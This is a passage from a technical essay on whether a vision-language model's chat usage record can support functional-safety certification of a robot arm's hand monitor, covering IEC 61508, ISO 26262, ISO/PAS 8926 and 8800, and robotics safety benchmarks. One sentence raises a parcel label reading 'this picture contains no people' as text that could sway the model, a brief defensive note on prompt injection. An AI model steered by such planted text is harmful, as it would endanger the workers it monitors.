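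- The applicant must show that data collection missed no safety-significant faults.
- The data must include the software version, the operating conditions, and the severity and correction of each detected fault.
- Experience from non-safety applications generally earns no credit unless it meets very stringent conditions.

The last point would rule out most claims based on chat, which is far from a safety application. The limit on the kind of credit would apply even if the maker found a perfect match. IEC 61508 makes proven in use a separate route, but under the regulators' position a perfect record only adds test results to the case, and the applicant still has to show by other means that the design is sound.

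The positions don't bind the maker of a warehouse arm. They are not a standard, and the task force wrote most of them for the reactor systems most important to safety. A robot maker could reasonably argue that a packing line needs less thorough documentation of its evidence than a reactor does, but the requirement for the same input profile follows from the formula, however severe an accident would be.

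The document recommends statistical testing where practicable. It gives the example of 50,000 representative tests without a failure to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand with 99% confidence, and it advises extreme caution with claims below 10⁻⁴ per demand or per year. The arm's target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour comes to about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per year of non-stop running, which is within the range these regulators would consider. The difficulty for the arm is showing that the tests are representative.

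### What could carry over

Chat data may still support smaller claims, even if a failure rate measured in chat does not transfer directly to a robot. A chat service probably receives pictures of more unusual objects and people than any fleet of robots will ever encounter. If ChatGPT received 180 million picture questions a week in mid-2025, as assumed earlier, something that appears in one picture in a million would have turned up 180 times a week. A fleet of 200 packing cells, with a few hundred workers between them, might never encounter someone with a prosthetic hand or with henna up to the wrist.

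To use this variety, the maker would need access to the stored pictures, and staff to search them and mark the model's mistakes. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can remove their causes, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Chat logs suit debug testing, because developers can use the mistakes in them to decide what to photograph in the bin. Finding no missed hands in the logs would be weak evidence that the model detects hands in blurred views from above, because the logs contain few such views.

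#### Reweighting the chat record

The maker can also use the formula to correct for a different profile. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 close views from chat and find 500 failures. The estimate for θ is 5%, with a 95% margin of about 0.4 percentage points. Replacing the share of close views in chat with the robot's 60% gives a failure rate on the robot of between 2.7% and 3.3%. Reviewers can also oversample difficult pictures and reduce their weight in the sum afterwards, a technique called importance sampling.

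*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often a pretrained classifier errs on small variations of an input, then combines these local estimates according to the operational profile. Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar for language models. It combines results from separate subject areas, weighted by a given profile, and reports the overall estimate as a range to reflect uncertainty about the assessor's prior beliefs.

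Some older methods for applying a failure rate to a new use don't work for neural networks. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts the bound on a program's failure rate according to how often each section of its code runs in the new use. It assumes that each fault sits in one section and causes failures in proportion to how often that section runs. A typical VLM runs the same code for every picture of a given size, whether it shows a menu or a glove. The method would therefore predict the same failure rate for chat and for the robot, even if the model misreads the robot's pictures more often.

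A maker who wants to reweight a chat record needs four things:

- the share of each kind of picture in chat
- the share of each kind on the robot
- logged pictures, with failures labelled by the arm's definition
- evidence that the model fails equally often on pictures of the same kind in both uses

The publisher could supply the first and much of the third. The maker has to estimate the robot's shares before the robot has run, and will probably get some wrong. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest guarding against such errors with extra tests of the rare classes. In their example with 3,000 tests, the failure limit can rise about 40-fold if any one class's share grows by ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests of the rarest class reduces that rise to at most 2.3-fold.

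They also give a formula for a tester who knows only that no class will exceed a certain share of the inputs. For 95% confidence, the number of failure-free tests each class needs is 3 times that share, divided by the target failure probability. If the maker used the 9,600 groups from the earlier scheme for partitioning the arm's camera images, and no group exceeded 10%, it would need 300 failure-free pictures in each group to support a failure rate of one in 1,000. The total would be 2.9 million pictures, which is expensive but possible. A rate of one in 200 million would take 60 million pictures in each group.

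Reweighting is therefore much better at ruling a model out than at proving it safe. With 10,000 labelled pictures, the maker in the first example learns that the robot would fail on about 3% of its pictures, and can reject the model before building anything. If the model failed on none of the labelled pictures, the maker would know only that the failure rate on close views is probably below 0.03%. That is a good reason to continue testing, and the maker could also use it as a starting estimate to update with data from hours of robot operation.

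#### Faults that don't depend on the picture

Some faults do not depend on what the picture shows. For example, the software that runs the model might crash when memory runs low, or return an empty answer after several days without a restart. Such a fault has the same θ for every kind of picture, and the shares p_k add up to 1 in any use, so it adds the same amount to the failure rate in chat and on the robot. For these faults, the chat record does apply to the robot, and heavy public use is good at exposing them.

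A proven-in-use claim based on chat requires the robot to run the same execution software, and usually to have the same type of processor and a similar load, because a program can run out of memory on a robot's computer long before it does in a data centre. The nuclear regulators make a similar recommendation for different systems built on a common platform. A vendor may evaluate their operating experience together after comparing how each system's operating profile has exercised the platform's functions.

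This credit covers only the execution software, which engineers can already review by ordinary methods, so the record only saves them some work. It also does little for the worker's safety if the maker has programmed the arm to stop whenever it receives an empty or late reply. Most of these faults then stop the arm, and the main benefit of a long record is fewer interruptions to the packing line.

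## Tests of vision-language models on robot scenes

A maker who reweights a chat record assumes that the model fails equally often on the same kind of picture in chat and on the robot. Only the publishers have the chat logs needed to check this directly. Researchers have instead asked VLMs about robot scenes, tested robot policies in altered surroundings, and counted how often robots finish a task unsafely.

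### Questions about robot scenes

*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google's report on its first robot models of that name, introduced ERQA, a set of test questions on "embodied reasoning", the understanding of space, objects and movement that a robot needs. Google found that the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 could already locate objects in three dimensions and match points between two views of a scene. This favours people making proven-in-use or safety-element-out-of-context claims, because the model gained these abilities from general training.

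Google still uses ERQA, sometimes as part of an average. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* averages results from 15 tests, including VSI-Bench, which tests estimates of distances and sizes in videos of rooms. A poor result on distances barely changes such an average, which is the same weakness that a chat service's overall failure rate has.

*ERQA-Plus* (2026) reports results by type of question. The best model it tested, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered 83.4% of questions correctly but was weak at spatial reasoning, ordering the steps of a task, and predicting events and people's intentions. Prediction matters at the parcel bin because a hand outside the arm's path may be in it half a second later. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B scored slightly higher on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, but the two question sets differ in difficulty, so the scores don't measure how much performance drops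 in robot scenes.

These models also have difficulty with timing. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did better at finding the moment when something happened, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3% accuracy. Its average error was 0.96 seconds, while the arm's specification allows 200 milliseconds for a stop signal.

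Gemini Robotics ER 2 monitors human safety better than its parent model. The previous version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, had a higher success rate than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash on all four robot tasks on which Google DeepMind (2026) compared them.

### Watching a robot near people

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) reports the test closest to the arm's problem. It uses short clips, each showing three moments, from simulations of a mobile robot sharing furnished rooms with a person. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's judgement. In one task, the model decides whether the robot is moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it decides whether a collision will happen within about a second. Each task has 450 clips, 150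 for each answer.

Wang and colleagues tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They scored the models by Macro-F1. For each possible answer, this measure combines the share of true cases the model found with how often the model was right when it gave that answer, then averages across answers. Random guessing would score about 33%. The best model result was 56%, and a human expert reached 74%.

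| What the clip shows | Average accuracy | Range across test set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Robot touching the person | 39% | 15–63% |
| Robot touching its surroundings | 21% | 2–43% |
| Robot close to the person, no contact | 79% | 47–93% |
| Collision with the person about to happen | 57% | 31–77% |
| Collision with the surroundings about to happen | 34% | 15–42% |
| Near miss, no collision about to happen | 44% | 8–86% |

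The 39% may understate how many contacts with people would trigger a stop, because a model that mistook contact with a person for contact with a table would answer wrongly but still stop the robot. Using ordinary colour images from the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 falsely warned of a collision in 77% of near misses, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64% and the robotics model in 34%. A worker who shares a bin with the arm causes near misses all day, so an arm with GPT-5.5 as its monitor would stop almost as often as one with a laser scanner.

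Two extra camera views from outside the robot raised GPT-5.5's score for recognising contact with a person from 61.5 to 72.6, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did not benefit. A map of the room seen from above cut the robotics model's false alarms to 6%, but its Macro-F1 for recognising current contact fell to 24%. The human expert also struggled to recognise contact with the surroundings from the robot's and the person's viewpoints, because no camera showed the robot's whole body. Some errors therefore come from camera placement, and a better model would still make them.

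These results are evidence against the broad idea that a popular general-purpose model can already monitor collisions. They are weaker evidence about the arm, because its fixed camera only has to show whether a hand is in the bin. OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since the paper appeared in May. Even a perfect score on 150 clips of contact with a person would show only that a model's miss rate is probably below 2%.

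Wang and colleagues report that the same kinds of failure also occurred in real recordings, but people may cause problems that simulations don't reproduce. *LEASH* (2026) studied robots that general-purpose AI models control directly. The robots worked smoothly in simulated scenes but struggled to balance their task with human-robot collaboration in similar scenes with real people nearby. The paper calls this the "Human-Presence Gap".

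A robot has to respect its own limits as well as recognise people. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, summarises ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind test that covers force and reach limits for particular robots. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each violated such limits at least 30% of the time. According to Hansen and Xu, the newer Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows safety instructions better than its predecessor. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume only when the area was clear.

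### Robot policies in altered scenes

Most robustness tests of complete policies start from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm handles household objects. LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects moved slightly (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, *LIBERO-PRO*, 2025), so a policy can score above 90% by repeating memorised movements.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing one thing at a time. For five of them, the table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

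| Policy | No change | Camera view | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |

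These differences are too large to be due to chance. According to *DIVA* (2026), LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variants, 1,599 of them with a changed camera, and each evaluation runs every variant once. With 1,599 runs, the 95% margin of error on a success rate is at most about 2.5 percentage points.

The first three policies share the backbone Prismatic, and the last two share PaliGemma. If either backbone had a long public record, every policy built on it would share that record. Yet when the camera view changed, π0-FAST completed four times as many tasks as π0, and removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT lowered its success rate by 43 percentage points. These differences come from the policies' design and training, which chat users never test.

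Rewording the instructions did less damage than most other changes, but this may be because the policies largely ignore them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often fetched the original object. Zhou and colleagues saw a policy reach for a bottle of salad dressing after they had removed it, and carry out the usual movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. Years of public use may show that a backbone understands requests, but a policy that ignores its instructions doesn't use that ability.

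Newer policies are more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026), which describes a policy that also learns to predict how a scene will change, reports 96.2% success with altered starting poses. But the policy reached only 60.9% with altered camera views, about 15 points behind the best competitor, and 58.4% with altered layouts. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 98.3% success under changed lighting and 69.7% with altered camera views. A fixed camera above a bin avoids much of the problem with camera views, as long as it stays in position.

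*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies in 93,800 simulated runs, using 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths each. The policies completed 79% to 97% of tasks without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success rates to an average of a third of their normal level. Parcels at the bin constantly block the view in this way.

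Some of these disturbances, such as errors in the reported gripper position and delayed movement commands, have no equivalent in chat, so chat logs contain no evidence about them. Policies kept 39% of their normal success rate with the position errors and 48% with the delays.

The motion blur results show how hard it is to sort pictures into kinds that each have one failure rate. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success with mild blur and 2.2% with strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at every strength. If a maker treated "blurred pictures" as one kind, the failure rate would depend mostly on how much blur the chat pictures contained.

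None of these tests measures dangerous failures. A policy that leaves a can of soup on the table fails the task without hurting anyone. The tests also cover complete policies after robot training, so they don't measure how well the backbone would detect a hand before that training. They are also too coarse to verify the failure rate the arm must meet. Even if all 93,800 LIBERO-MOR runs had succeeded, the failure rate could still have been about one in 31,000, whereas the arm is allowed to miss only one reach in 200 million.

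### Finishing a task safely

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, tested whether policies that complete a task do so safely. They kept existing simulated tasks unchanged and checked each run against up to eight limits. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the arm pushed another object more than 5 millimetres, or it tilted something it was carrying by more than 15 degrees.

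Eighteen policies were tested on LIBERO, with 800 runs each. Fifteen completed more than 90% of the tasks, and each of those broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. On RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, nine policies broke a limit in 38% to 56% of the runs they completed successfully.

Policies that completed more tasks were not always safer. On LIBERO, GR00T N1.7 completed 94.2% of tasks against OpenVLA's 69.4%, but it stayed within the limits in 72.0% of runs against OpenVLA's 77.4%. In the kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded nearly twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but each stayed within the limits in about half of its runs. An operating record that counts only completed tasks would not show how often a robot stayed within the limits.

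These percentages are not injury rates, because a run can break a limit without harming anyone, for example by pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, so the task may be impossible to complete without breaking one. The simulated scenes contain no people, and the simulator blurs the force of very short impacts. In a small trial with a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 34%.

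Fan and colleagues also reduced the problem by training π0.5 on 607 pairs of successful runs, each with one safe run and one unsafe run. Averaged over three attempts, the share of runs within the limits rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. But this training changes the weights, so a maker who improves a policy this way would have to start a new operating record.

### Hazards that depend on the situation

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks, one safe and one hazardous, with matching layouts and movements, like handing a baby a toy or a knife. They fine-tuned four policies on the safe tasks only. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones.

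The same thing happened on a real arm running π0, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby. The policy completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones across five groups of tasks, with 100 trials of each instruction. In the baby task, it completed the safe version in 89% of trials and the hazardous version in 82%.

The underlying VLMs appear able to recognise more hazards than the policies' behaviour suggests. When Chen, Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as a separate judge, given a picture and the robot's instruction, it flagged 83% of the hazardous tasks and wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. It flagged every fire and electrical hazard but no case where someone's belongings would be damaged or lost. For physical harm to people, the category closest to the arm's, it flagged 93% of the hazardous tasks but also 22% of the safe ones.

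Given only the picture, the judge detected 24% of the hazards. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a picture of a power bank beside a stove doesn't show what the robot was told to do with the power bank. The arm's monitor has an easier problem in this respect, because a hand in a bin is visible without an instruction.

Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for movement suppresses or bypasses the VLM's knowledge of hazards. If so, a chat record showing that the model recognises dangerous requests wouldn't apply to a policy built from it. Their experiment doesn't settle the question, since the judge and the policies used different networks.

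After training on examples of refusal, the real arm completed far fewer hazardous trials, only 2 of 500, and remained about as good at the safe tasks. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%, at 95% confidence. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and hazardous versions looked or sounded alike.

### What web pretraining contributes

Li and colleagues credit pretrained models with helping robots adapt to new objects and follow varied instructions. Their survey treats RT-2 as a turning point because its developers trained one network on both web data and robot demonstrations and had it output movements as text. Fei and colleagues found that π0 and π0-FAST, which had more varied training, were generally more robust. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, π0.5 completed 38% of one group of tasks after the objects had moved, while OpenVLA and π0 completed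 none.

These comparisons can't show how much of the benefit comes from web data, because the policies also differ in size, robot data and design. A cleaner experiment would be to train the same policy twice on the same robot data, once from web-trained weights and once from random weights, and test both on unfamiliar objects.

Another comparison suggests that the benefit depends on how developers connect the VLM to the rest of the policy. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes w²VLA, in which a high-level planner handles the instruction before another part of the network generates movements. The policy's success rate stayed at 88.6% when the instructions were reworded, but fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. The paper attributes the lack of robustness in such policies to the way they use the VLM's output, not to the VLM itself.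 Even if this is right, an assessor still has to judge the policy as built.

Even if pretraining clearly helped, chat use would not measure the robot's failure rate. Suppose a publisher released the same weights under two names, and a billion people used one copy while nobody used the other. Both copies would have had the same pretraining and would detect hands equally well in the robot arm. Use of the first copy would show only how the model handled the pictures people sent.

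The arm's maker therefore has a good reason to start from a pretrained backbone, but would still need to test it at the bin. For example, a hand detector trained from scratch might miss one gloved hand in 20, and one built on a pretrained backbone only one in 1,000. Pretraining would have cut the miss rate by a factor of 50, but the detector would still miss hands 200,000 times as often as the arm's target allows.

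## Qualifying the model as a software component under ISO 26262

Clause 12 of ISO 26262-8 describes software component qualification, the carmakers' procedure for reusing existing software. It doesn't require evidence of operating hours, so a robot maker that stops relying on the VLM's record of use in chat could still try to qualify the model from documents and test results.

### A car standard for a warehouse arm

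Part 8 applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds (ISO, 2018). The arm is machinery, so qualifying the model under clause 12 cannot show that the arm meets ISO 10218 or IEC 61508. According to a note in the scope, ISO 26262 and standards for other applications can complement each other, so a robot maker may borrow the method and offer the result as supporting evidence.

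Robot developers have good reasons to borrow from ISO 26262. Clause 12 covers libraries and other ready-made software, and a downloaded model is closer to a library than to newly written code. Carmakers have also had to deal with neural networks that recognise people and signs, so much of the published work on fitting such networks into safety standards concerns vehicles.

The maker first needs an ASIL, because the required evidence depends on it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table carmakers use to assign one. A crushed hand would probably be severity class S2, a severe injury that the person is likely to survive. The worker reaches into the bin all day, which gives the highest exposure class, E4. The result is ASIL B if the worker could usually pull back in time (controllability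 class C2) and ASIL C if not (C3). These classes describe drivers and traffic, so they are only a rough guide for the arm.

### The dossier, line by line

Eclipse S-CORE's *ISO 26262*, a list kept by an open-source car software project, has six numbered requirements and three documents to produce for Clause 12. The maker needs a specification of the component and evidence that the component meets it and suits the intended use. The original developers must also have followed an appropriate national or international standard.

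Assume again that an unmodified, downloaded VLM runs beside the policy and answers the same yes-or-no question about every frame, always with the more probable answer. The dossier would then look roughly like this:

| Line in the dossier | What the maker could enter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and configuration | Checksum of the weights, question, image size, software versions | Available |
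| Functions and accuracy | A requirement for detecting hands in this bin, written by the maker | Obtainable |
| Functions of the whole model | A complete description of what it does with any picture and question | Impossible at present |
| Response time and resource use | Measurements on the arm's own computer | Obtainable |
| Behaviour in overload | Stop the arm if an answer is late or missing | Obtainable |
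| Behaviour on a frame the model can't interpret | Nothing reliable, because a wrong "no" looks like a correct one | Impossible at present |
| Known anomalies and workarounds | A list of the weaknesses that tests have found | Obtainable, but never complete |
| Development process | For the weights, a record that the publisher followed a recognised standard | Impossible at present |
| Tests against the requirements | Labelled frames from the bin, including unusual ones | Obtainable, up to a limited failure rate |
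| Code coverage (ASIL D) | A figure close to 100% | Obtainable, but uninformative |
| Suitability for the intended use | A comparison of the specification with the arm's needs | Obtainable |
| Unchanged component | The same checksum at every start-up | Available |

The maker can complete most lines about the execution software. Response time is manageable because a one-word answer about a picture of fixed size requires about the same amount of arithmetic each time. Timing measurements still have to cover the worst case, such as when the policy and the VLM compete for the same memory.

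A VLM differs from an ordinary library in how its known anomalies can be handled. A library's list of anomalies might include a function that returns the wrong result for temperatures below zero, and the integrator can then check the sign before calling it. The arm's maker might record that the VLM misses grey gloves on grey parcels in poor light, give the workers orange gloves, and add a lamp. This workaround is useful, but the VLM may have other weaknesses that nobody can find by inspecting the model.

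Evidence about a model's development process has to come from its publisher. Open-source software already had this problem in 2018. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explained that ISO 26262 permits outside modules developed to the necessary safety standards, but developers of automated vehicles were relying heavily on tools and libraries that did not qualify. An engineer can make up for some missing documentation by studying the source code, but cannot tell from a model's weights which images the publisher left out of the training data.

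A qualification is valid only for the unchanged component. Robot makers can meet this rule more easily than the proven-in-use conditions, because they can fine-tune the model first and then qualify the result. Every later round of training would require new tests. An assessor might object that a network the maker has just retrained is no longer existing software, and ask the maker to develop it under the full standard.

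### Specification and coverage

Two kinds of evidence in the dossier, a complete specification and a measure of test coverage, are hard to produce for a neural network. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined how much of ISO 26262 still applies without a complete specification. They went through the 83 methods in Part 6, on software development, and separated the effect of being unable to fully specify a task such as recognising a pedestrian from the effect of being unable to interpret a trained network by reading it.

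For each obstacle, Salay and Czarnecki counted the methods an engineer could still apply. They weighted highly recommended methods twice as heavily as recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs. Verification here means checks such as inspections and walkthroughs, while testing means running the software.

| Component | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
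|---|---|---|
| Has a specification, but people can't interpret it | 26% | 97% |
| People can interpret it, but it has no specification | 50% | 52% |

A downloaded VLM has both problems, so its share in each column can't exceed the lower figure. At most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods apply. If the maker could supply a full specification, nearly all the testing methods would become usable, but still only about a quarter of the verification methods. These figures show how many methods engineers can apply, and an applicable method may still reveal little about a network.

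Writing a specification is feasible if the function is narrow. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, does so for a car's stop-sign detector in an example published by BSI, the British standards body. He starts from the number of missed signs that is acceptable per 1,000 miles of driving. He then considers how many frames the car receives of each sign and how much distance it needs to stop comfortably. From this he derives three requirements:

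- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- When no sign is there, it must correctly report none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins also specifies the input space, both as an environment (the roads and conditions in which the car may drive) and as data (the size and resolution of the images). A separate program can reject images that are too dark or too noisy and trigger a safe state.

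The arm's maker could follow the same steps, working back from the permitted number of missed reaches to a requirement per frame. About 60 independent frames without a miss would support a 95% detection rate at 95% confidence. The test can be this small because most of the safety then depends on the program that combines the frames, but that program can't help if the network misses the same glove in every frame. Hands are also harder to specify than stop signs, which have a fixed design.

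Coverage is harder to fix. The maker can achieve requirement coverage, which means that every requirement has tests. Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run, for example the share of its lines or branches. In ordinary software, an untested branch is an obvious place to look for faults. But a typical VLM runs the same code whatever the picture shows, so one photograph of an empty bin can bring structural coverage close to 100%, and a million photographs of hands would barely change it.

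Clause 12 requires structural coverage only at ASIL D, so at ASIL B or C the maker could leave it out. The assessor would still need another way to judge whether the tests had exercised the network enough. Sorting frames into groups, as for the IEC 61508 claim, only helps find gaps in the test images. Researchers have also suggested measuring how many of a network's internal units the tests activate, but a test set can activate them all without including an image of a hand half covered by a parcel.

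Qualifying the VLM is difficult because it lacks both a specification and a meaningful coverage measure. The missing specification is the bigger problem for the VLM as a general product, because nobody can list everything it should do. Once the maker has narrowed its job to detecting hands in one bin, they can set a clear pass mark for a test. The main problem is then the lack of a meaningful coverage measure, because the maker can't use coverage to justify relying on the network for pictures outside the test.

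### Pre-existing software under ISO/PAS 8926

Clause 12 works best for software with an orderly history. For other software there is ISO/PAS 8926, a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a subject is ready for a full standard. The specification, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), defines a pre-existing element as off-the-shelf or custom software that was neither built to order nor developed to ISO 26262. A downloaded VLM fits this definition, although ISO illustrates the general rules with an operating system and a device driver.

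The specification sorts each element by provenance and complexity. Provenance is P1 if the developers followed an appropriate standard, P2 if there are gaps that are acceptable or manageable, and P3 otherwise. Complexity is C1 if no measure indicates high complexity, C2 if some do but the risk is acceptable or manageable, and C3 otherwise. Together they determine the route:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
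| C1 | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2 | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3 | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Class I elements go through clause 12. Class II elements need additional safety activities, which the maker must plan and justify. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, an element rated P1 and C2 may use clause 12 if its development evidence suggests that the risk from complexity is low enough.

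The VLM's provenance is P3 unless its publisher supplies much better records. Its complexity rating depends on what the maker measures. ISO mentions lines of code and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program). The code that runs a VLM can be fairly short and have few branches, so a maker who used only these measures could report C1 and arrive at Class II.

That result would be hard to defend. ISO also allows qualitative measures and requires a rationale for the ones chosen. It defines complexity as how difficult software is to understand and verify, and by that definition a model with billions of learned parameters belongs in C3. Combined with P3, this puts the VLM in the cell that ISO marks as not recommended for functional safety. ISO does not forbid such use, but a maker would need an unusually good argument for it.

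If the publisher documented its training data, tests and changes well enough for an assessor to accept P2, the VLM would move out of that cell and into Class II, even though its weights would be just as hard to interpret. The publisher's cooperation would therefore help more than extra hours of chat, which don't affect the classification.

Class II still involves work better suited to conventional software. When design information is insufficient, ISO requires the integrator to analyse the architecture afterwards and identify its sub-elements. The maker of a vision-language model can separate the image encoder from the language model but cannot identify the part that recognises gloves.

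An integrator must also show that unused functions don't interfere with safety or can be left out. Engineers can often remove an unused feature from a library when building a program, but a vision-language model uses the same weights to read text and to find hands. A parcel label printed with "this picture contains no people" could conceivably sway the model's answer. Where engineers cannot switch a function off, ISO suggests call-flow analysis or simulation. Call-flow analysis traces which parts of a program call which others, and it would find nothing here because reading and detecting run through the same code. Simulated frames with misleading labels would be a better test.

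The specification also covers external safety mechanisms that detect and control an element's failures, as the laser scanner could do on the arm.

### When a missed hand is not a malfunction

ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning systems, and Part 8 expressly excludes their nominal performance. A network that runs exactly as its developers trained it but misses a glove has arguably reached the limit of its ability rather than malfunctioned. Carmakers handle such limits under another standard, ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A completed clause 12 dossier could therefore omit the arm's main danger, which would need a separate analysis.

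Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give an example from cars that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The perception software might wrongly classify a road as suitable. This hazard received no ASIL in the ISO 26262 analysis because the driver remains responsible for the car. However, the SOTIF analysis identified a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, which called for further assessment of the remaining risk. A robot maker should likewise not assume that a VLM without a safety rating is harmless.

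ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles. According to UL, a safety certification company, it handles malfunctions by adapting clauses from Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, and performance limits by extending ISO 21448. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* lists trained models among the AI elements it covers. The scope also includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle that could affect its safety, which would matter if a driverless van sent its pictures to a model in a data centre.

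ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has less specific requirements than clause 12. It concludes that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptable risk. Developers instead build an assurance argument for each project, a structured case with evidence that the system is safe enough. ISO says the document covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning and doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

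No heading in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions pretrained or third-party models. The headings do cover retraining and re-releasing a model, and the life cycle of a dataset, from safety analysis and requirements to validation and maintenance. The arm's maker can do the dataset work for its own pictures of the bin but not for the web data used to pretrain the backbone, so the assurance argument would have to explain why tests of the finished network make up for that gap.

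Newer proposals try to restore a connection between methods and ASILs. *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, notes that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system achieves an ASIL. Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke of CARIAD propose adding data preparation, model training and deployment as development phases. Each phase must produce results with defined properties, such as robustness, and the ASIL achieved depends on how effectively those properties are tested. They take the idea of rating test methods by rigour from IEC 61508.

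Salay and Czarnecki had asked which existing ISO 26262 methods still worked. CARIAD adds methods made for machine learning, which give developers practical ways to address data and robustness. One Volkswagen developer says the concept helped his team find gaps in the data they had selected. The weak point is the rating, because justifying a higher ASIL requires knowing that a test method finds enough of a network's dangerous errors, and CARIAD's account gives no measurements of this. Two of the three phases also take place before a robot maker downloads a VLM, so the maker could apply them only to its own fine-tuning.

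### The proven-in-use conditions in clause 14

ISO 26262 has its own proven-in-use argument in clause 14 of Part 8. It uses a 70% confidence level, so a chat service could reach the required hours fairly easily. The possible candidates also include widely used commercial products not intended for cars. For both reasons, the argument initially seems well suited to a popular VLM.

The worked example in Part 10 of the first edition begins by defining the vehicle system and the candidate, meaning the element with the record, and then analyses changes, as the contents list from ISO (2012) shows. The same steps for the public VLM give these results:

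| Condition in clause 14 | Position of the VLM in the arm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An exactly identified candidate | Checksum for downloaded weights, or version records from a chat service | Available or obtainable |
| The same or very similar conditions of use | Chat users' photographs against frames from the bin | Impossible at present |
| Analysis of changes since the earlier use | A list of changes to the camera, question, settings and processor | Obtainable, but only tests can show their effect |
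| Controlled versions and changes during service | Records at the chat company, none for downloaded copies | Obtainable only from a chat company |
| Field data on observable incidents | Reports of missed hands | Impossible at present |
| Copies observed in vehicles | None, since the record comes from data centres and private computers | Impossible at present |

The clause's analysis of changes covers configuration and surroundings as well as the model itself, so a copy with identical weights still has changes to analyse. Fixing the prompt and always taking the most probable answer change the configuration, and placing the camera above a bin changes the surroundings. An engineer can list these changes in an afternoon, but measuring their effect on how often the model misses a hand would take many thousands of labelled pictures.

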